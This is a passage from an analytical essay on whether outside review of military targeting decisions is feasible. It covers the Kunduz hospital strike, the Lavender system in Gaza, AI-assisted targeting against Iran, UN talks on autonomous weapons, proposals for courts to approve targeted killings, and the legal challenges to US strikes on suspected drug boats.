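In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to the US military's account, the crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates led to an open field, so the crew chose a nearby building that seemed to fit the description, which was the hospital. Just before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched an entry on the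 list of protected sites.

The firing began at 2:08 a.m., and MSF reached an American officer by phone at 2:20. Headquarters did not realize the mistake until 2:37, after the aircraft had stopped firing. The duty to cancel the attack was of little use because the warning took 17 minutes to get through. MSF asked for an inquiry by the fact-finding commission, but the United States and Afghanistan did not give the necessary consent.

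People made all these decisions, and simple software could have helped. It can compare a target's coordinates with a list of protected sites in well under a second and block the shot if they match, much as the border laser's automatic checks do. This check would protect a listed hospital but not a family in an unlisted house.

### Checking targets that a machine suggests

The duty to verify is harder to meet when software produces targets faster than officers can examine them. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual Palestinians in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. The magazine's sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers early in the war often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing.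 The median time Utah's judges took to approve a search was more than eight times as long.

The officers used the 20 seconds mainly to check that the target was male, since the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. This check can't catch a man whom the software marked by mistake. According to the same report, the army had examined a sample of several hundred people and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked, and most of the men among them would have passed.

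The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal conditions. The two accounts may partly describe different things, since officers can skip an examination that the rules require. Timestamped logs of what each officer opened would help show whether they examined the targets, but the military has not published any.

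Much less is known about the war with Iran. The US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but checking each target could have taken longer. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would have had almost half an hour for each one, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war. No figure comparable to the 20 seconds in Gaza has emerged. Public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in individual attacks, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

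Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the US command in the region, said in March 2026 that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He also said that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. If officers use the saved time to check targets, verification could improve. If commanders use it to attack more targets, each target may get the same amount of checking as before, or less.

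### The states' text on autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, governments have been discussing weapons that choose their own targets. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted a "set of elements" that a future agreement might contain.

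The experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), relied on what it called "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide this, states should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
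- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.

States should also review the weapon's legality before deploying it, check major modifications, and act against automation bias. They must have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken the law of war.

Timely deactivation would let commanders carry out their duty to cancel an attack, but only if they know that something is wrong. At Kunduz, the crew could have stopped firing at any moment but did not know that the target was a hospital. It is sensible for a weapon to disable itself when it loses contact, though an attacker may prefer it to continue if the enemy is jamming the signal.

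The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, supported a fuller draft that the group's chair circulated in July 2026. That draft also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus might carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon still using the morning's classification would attack the children.

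Instead, the text became weaker. When the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September, he said he had shortened a closing paragraph to avoid "interfering in internal matters", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He did not say what the paragraph was about, but the December draft had ended with the duty to investigate incidents.

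The experts adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text still affirms the need for human control and judgement. But states including Russia and the United States secured the removal of references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of traceability matters most to a reviewer, because it concerns whether anyone can later reconstruct how the weapon reached its decision.

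According to IANS's account of the Post's report, the two delegations also removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The December draft has no clause in those words, so someone presumably added the requirement later. Nothing in the report suggests that the reviewers would have come from outside the attacking force.

The December draft has no clause giving an outsider a say over an individual attack, and the published descriptions of the adopted text don't mention one. The chair's summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covers the law of war, human control, reducing risks, and responsibility. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, Türkiye said before the adoption that, in its reading, the text creates no new legal obligations, doesn't require constant direct human control, and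 shouldn't oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Each state would conduct its own legal reviews.

### Which weapons the text covers

The adopted text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator. The chair explained on the last day that the test is what the system can do, not what its designers intended. He added that a weapon is covered if officers tell it to attack a category of target, such as tanks, and it finds the tanks itself. The text treats a "specific group of targets" separately, and he gave the example of a particular formation that officers have identified themselves.

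This distinction matches the one between deciding and enforcing quite well. Somebody could review an officer's decision to attack a particular column, but an officer who approves tanks in general as targets has approved a rule, and the machine makes the individual decisions.

Software that only suggests targets is treated differently because an officer still intervenes. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that the text under negotiation does not cover using AI to select targets, as the Israeli army did in Gaza. A twenty-second check by an officer may therefore be enough to put a system outside the rules. The UK Home Office made a similar argument about its visa tool.

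Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors and weapons, one sensor might spot a target, another confirm it, and any of several weapons attack it, with the combination changing from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance which components make up the autonomous weapon. An investigator would need logs from every component, recorded on synchronized clocks.

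An outsider could approve in advance the December draft's limits on area, duration and number of attacks, as with a missile battery's automatic mode. But the draft leaves those limits to the state that uses the weapon.

### Two more years of talks

On 21 November 2026, after a week-long conference in Geneva, the convention's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. According to A News, the experts can also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The members chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", the conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The English reports also use "elaborate".

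Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. Supporters argue that a machine can't make the complex judgments the law requires, and that without common rules each country will interpret human control in its own way.

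Russia told an earlier meeting that existing law applies in full to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose the form. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. A weapon that identifies tanks more accurately than a frightened gunner might do so, but this would have to be shown for each weapon and setting, which is harder without traceability.

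HeadTopics reports that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules, and that the United States wanted five years for the next stage. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing The Guardian, lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Germany's position seems less firm, since its foreign ministry said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol if other states could agree on one. China, Iran and Ukraine were among the countries that supported new binding rules or were prepared to.

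A binding treaty would probably not create an outside reviewer, because the dispute is about how much control the attacker must keep. The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would do more good than most forms of review, since nobody would need to review attacks that those weapons could not lawfully make.

### A court for targeted killings

In 2013, senators Dianne Feinstein and Angus King raised the idea of an outside court that would approve the US government's killing of citizens abroad. They modelled it on the foreign intelligence surveillance court, which approves individual wiretaps as well as the yearly section 702 procedures. Days earlier, in February, someone had leaked a Justice Department paper on when the government could kill a citizen abroad. In September 2011, an American drone strike in Yemen had killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen whom officials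 had chosen as a target and whom the government accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda.

The argument for such a court runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials often identify a named target long before they can strike, so there is time for a judge to rule.
2. Judges can weigh the evidence that a particular person is a dangerous member of an enemy group.
3. The officials who want to kill someone are badly placed to test their own case.
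4. A judge should therefore approve the name before anyone attacks.

Al-Awlaki's case supports the claim about time, because his father sued to prevent the killing more than a year before it happened. Judges also have relevant experience. Since 2008, federal judges in Washington have ruled on whether prisoners at Guantánamo Bay belonged to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, often relying on secret intelligence.

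Jeh Johnson, who had recently left his post as the Pentagon's top lawyer, set out the objections to requiring a judge's approval in a speech in March 2013. Whether a threat is imminent and whether soldiers could capture the target can change from hour to hour, so a judge's approval might soon be out of date. One answer is for the judge to rule on the person's identity and role, and for the commander to choose when to strike. But the judge would then rule without knowing who else would be with the target at the time of the strike.

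There is also sometimes more time for review than claims of urgency suggest. In August 2021 the US military watched a white car in Kabul by drone for about eight hours before a missile strike killed its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine others, seven of them children. The military believed he was preparing a bomb, but he worked for an American aid group. An Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, found no violation of the law, and recommended assigning someone on the strike team to challenge the others' assumptions. A reviewer could have used those hours to ask who occupied the office where Ahmadi had spent part of the day. But the military did not know Ahmadi's name, so a court that approved targets by name would never have received his case.

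The hearing would also be secret and one-sided. So is a wiretap application, but an officer can switch off a wiretap. Congress could appoint a lawyer with security clearance to argue for the target. The lawyer could challenge weak intelligence but couldn't ask the target where he had been on a certain day, which is often how an innocent person clears his name.

James Robertson, a former judge of the surveillance court, objected that judges exist to decide disputes between parties, not to approve killings in advance. Johnson doubted that the Constitution allowed courts to do this and expected many judges to dislike the task. Although these objections don't show that judges would rule badly, a reluctant judge might defer to the generals, and the government could then cite a quick approval as proof that the killing was lawful.

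In May 2013 President Obama acknowledged that a court to review decisions to use lethal force would involve a third branch of government, but said it raised serious constitutional issues. Congress never created one. Such a court could plausibly review a few well-documented names a year, but it could not have reviewed the 37,000 people Lavender identified. Even at one hour per person, that would take one judge more than 18 years of full-time work.

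### Review after the strike

The law professor Stephen Vladeck argued in 2013 that Congress should let victims' families sue for damages instead. The judge would hear a real dispute between two sides and would not have to rule while a missile crew waited. Even an award of one dollar could establish that a killing was unlawful. Such a ruling would not help the person who had died, but the threat of one might make officials more careful.

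Israel's Supreme Court had already adopted a form of later review in December 2006, when it ruled on a challenge by human rights groups to the army's targeted killings in the West Bank and Gaza. The court neither banned nor approved the practice as a whole. It required strong and convincing information about the target's identity and activities, and it forbade killing a civilian who was taking part in the fighting if less harmful means, such as arrest, were available. The expected harm to bystanders had to be proportionate. After an attack on a suspected civilian participant, the court required a thorough and independent investigation into whether the army had hit the right person and in what circumstances. Judges could review the investigators' findings, and innocent victims might be owed compensation.

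This is more than Article 57 requires, but the best-known inquiry was slow. In July 2002 Israel killed Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, by dropping a one-tonne bomb on a house in Gaza. The bomb also killed 13 civilians, most of them children. The government appointed a commission in 2008, and it reported in 2011. It found the harm to civilians disproportionate, blamed faulty intelligence, and recommended no prosecutions. A retired judge led the commission, but the other two members were a former general and a former security service official, so it was only partly independent. It would also be impossible to hold such an inquiry after every strike in a war with thousands of them.

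American courts have mostly refused to review such attacks before or after they happen. In 2010 Judge John Bates dismissed the suit by al-Awlaki's father, holding that the father had no standing and that the Constitution left the question to the elected branches. Bates also found it strange that the government needed a judge's approval to intercept the messages of a citizen abroad but denied that a judge could examine a decision to kill him.

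After al-Awlaki's death, his father sued again over that strike and another that killed al-Awlaki's 16-year-old son. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled in 2014 that the courts could hear the case, but she dismissed it because the law gave the family no right to damages from the officials. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over a strike in Yemen that killed a policeman and an imam who preached against al-Qaeda. It held that judges may not second-guess the president's choice of military targets. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote separately that congressional oversight was "a joke", though she agreed that precedent required the court's decision.

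The case of Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived several airstrikes in Syria, got a little further. He claimed that the United States had put him on a secret list of people to kill, which he could hardly prove without seeing the list. In 2018 Collyer ruled that a citizen in his position was entitled to due process. The government then invoked state secrets, and she dismissed the case. An appeals court later held that he had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American.

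### When interdiction becomes war

On 2 September 2025, US forces began destroying some suspected drug boats from the air instead of boarding them. By the end of that year the strikes had killed more than 100 people, and by autumn 2026 reports counted as many as 78 strikes. As far as anyone has reported, people chose the boats and ordered the attacks.

The US government told Congress in autumn 2025 that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that it regarded the smugglers as "unlawful combatants". It argued that the cartels' drugs kill Americans on a scale that amounts to an attack. A secret Justice Department opinion reportedly treats the cargo as a lawful target because its sale pays for the cartels' violence. If these claims are right, the law of war applies and the crew can be killed without a trial.

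Critics, including the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, reject the claim that this is an armed conflict. An armed conflict with a private group requires an organised armed force and sustained fighting, and selling a dangerous drug meets neither condition. Labelling a cartel a terrorist organisation lets the government freeze its money but doesn't authorise killing its members. Outside an armed conflict, officers may use lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life, and most of these boats posed no such threat when the missile hit.

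A 1973 law limits how long a president can fight without Congress's approval. The government has also told Congress that the strikes are not "hostilities" under that law, partly because the crews can't shoot back at American forces. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different laws, but it is hard to describe a campaign in which only one side can shoot as sustained fighting.

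Changing the label to armed conflict removes nearly every point at which a judge would have looked at the evidence, and the missile sinks most of the cargo and kills most of the witnesses. Prize courts judged captured ships in wartime, so war alone doesn't explain the loss of judicial review.

On 16 October 2025, the day of the drone-assisted cocaine seizure in the Caribbean, US forces also struck a semi-submersible vessel there, killing two of its crew. The US government sent the two survivors home to Ecuador and Colombia instead of putting them on trial, and Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime in Ecuador. If the United States had held the men as wartime prisoners, they could have asked a federal judge to decide whether there was a war.

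Outsiders cannot calculate the error rate. In fiscal year 2024, 27% of Coast Guard interdictions turned up no drugs. If the military chose boats no more accurately, boarding parties would have found no drugs on about 21 of 78 boats. The military may have better intelligence on the boats it chooses, but it has destroyed most of the evidence that could confirm this.

One attack is very hard to defend even under the government's own account of the law. The first strike, on 2 September, left two men clinging to the wreckage, and a second killed them about 40 minutes later. The law of war protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, and the Pentagon's manual gives an order to fire on them as an example of a clearly illegal one. The White House said that the admiral in charge had acted lawfully, and defenders of the strike argued that the men might still have saved the cargo. An outside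 reviewer would have had time to watch the video and rule before the second strike.

The strikes have led to several legal challenges. In December 2025 the family of a Colombian man killed in one of them complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which can investigate and make recommendations but can't compel the United States to follow them. Civil liberties groups sued for the release of the secret Justice Department opinion. In January 2026 relatives of two Trinidadian men, Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, sued the US government for damages in a federal court in Massachusetts. The relatives say the men were travelling home from Venezuela when a strike killed them in October 2025.

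The relatives rely partly on a 1920 law that lets families sue over wrongful deaths on the high seas. The law could give them the right to damages that al-Awlaki's father lacked in 2014. The 2017 appeals ruling on military targets came from a court in Washington and doesn't bind judges in Massachusetts, but the government can urge them to follow its reasoning. To determine whether the deaths were wrongful, a judge may first have to decide whether the men died in a war.
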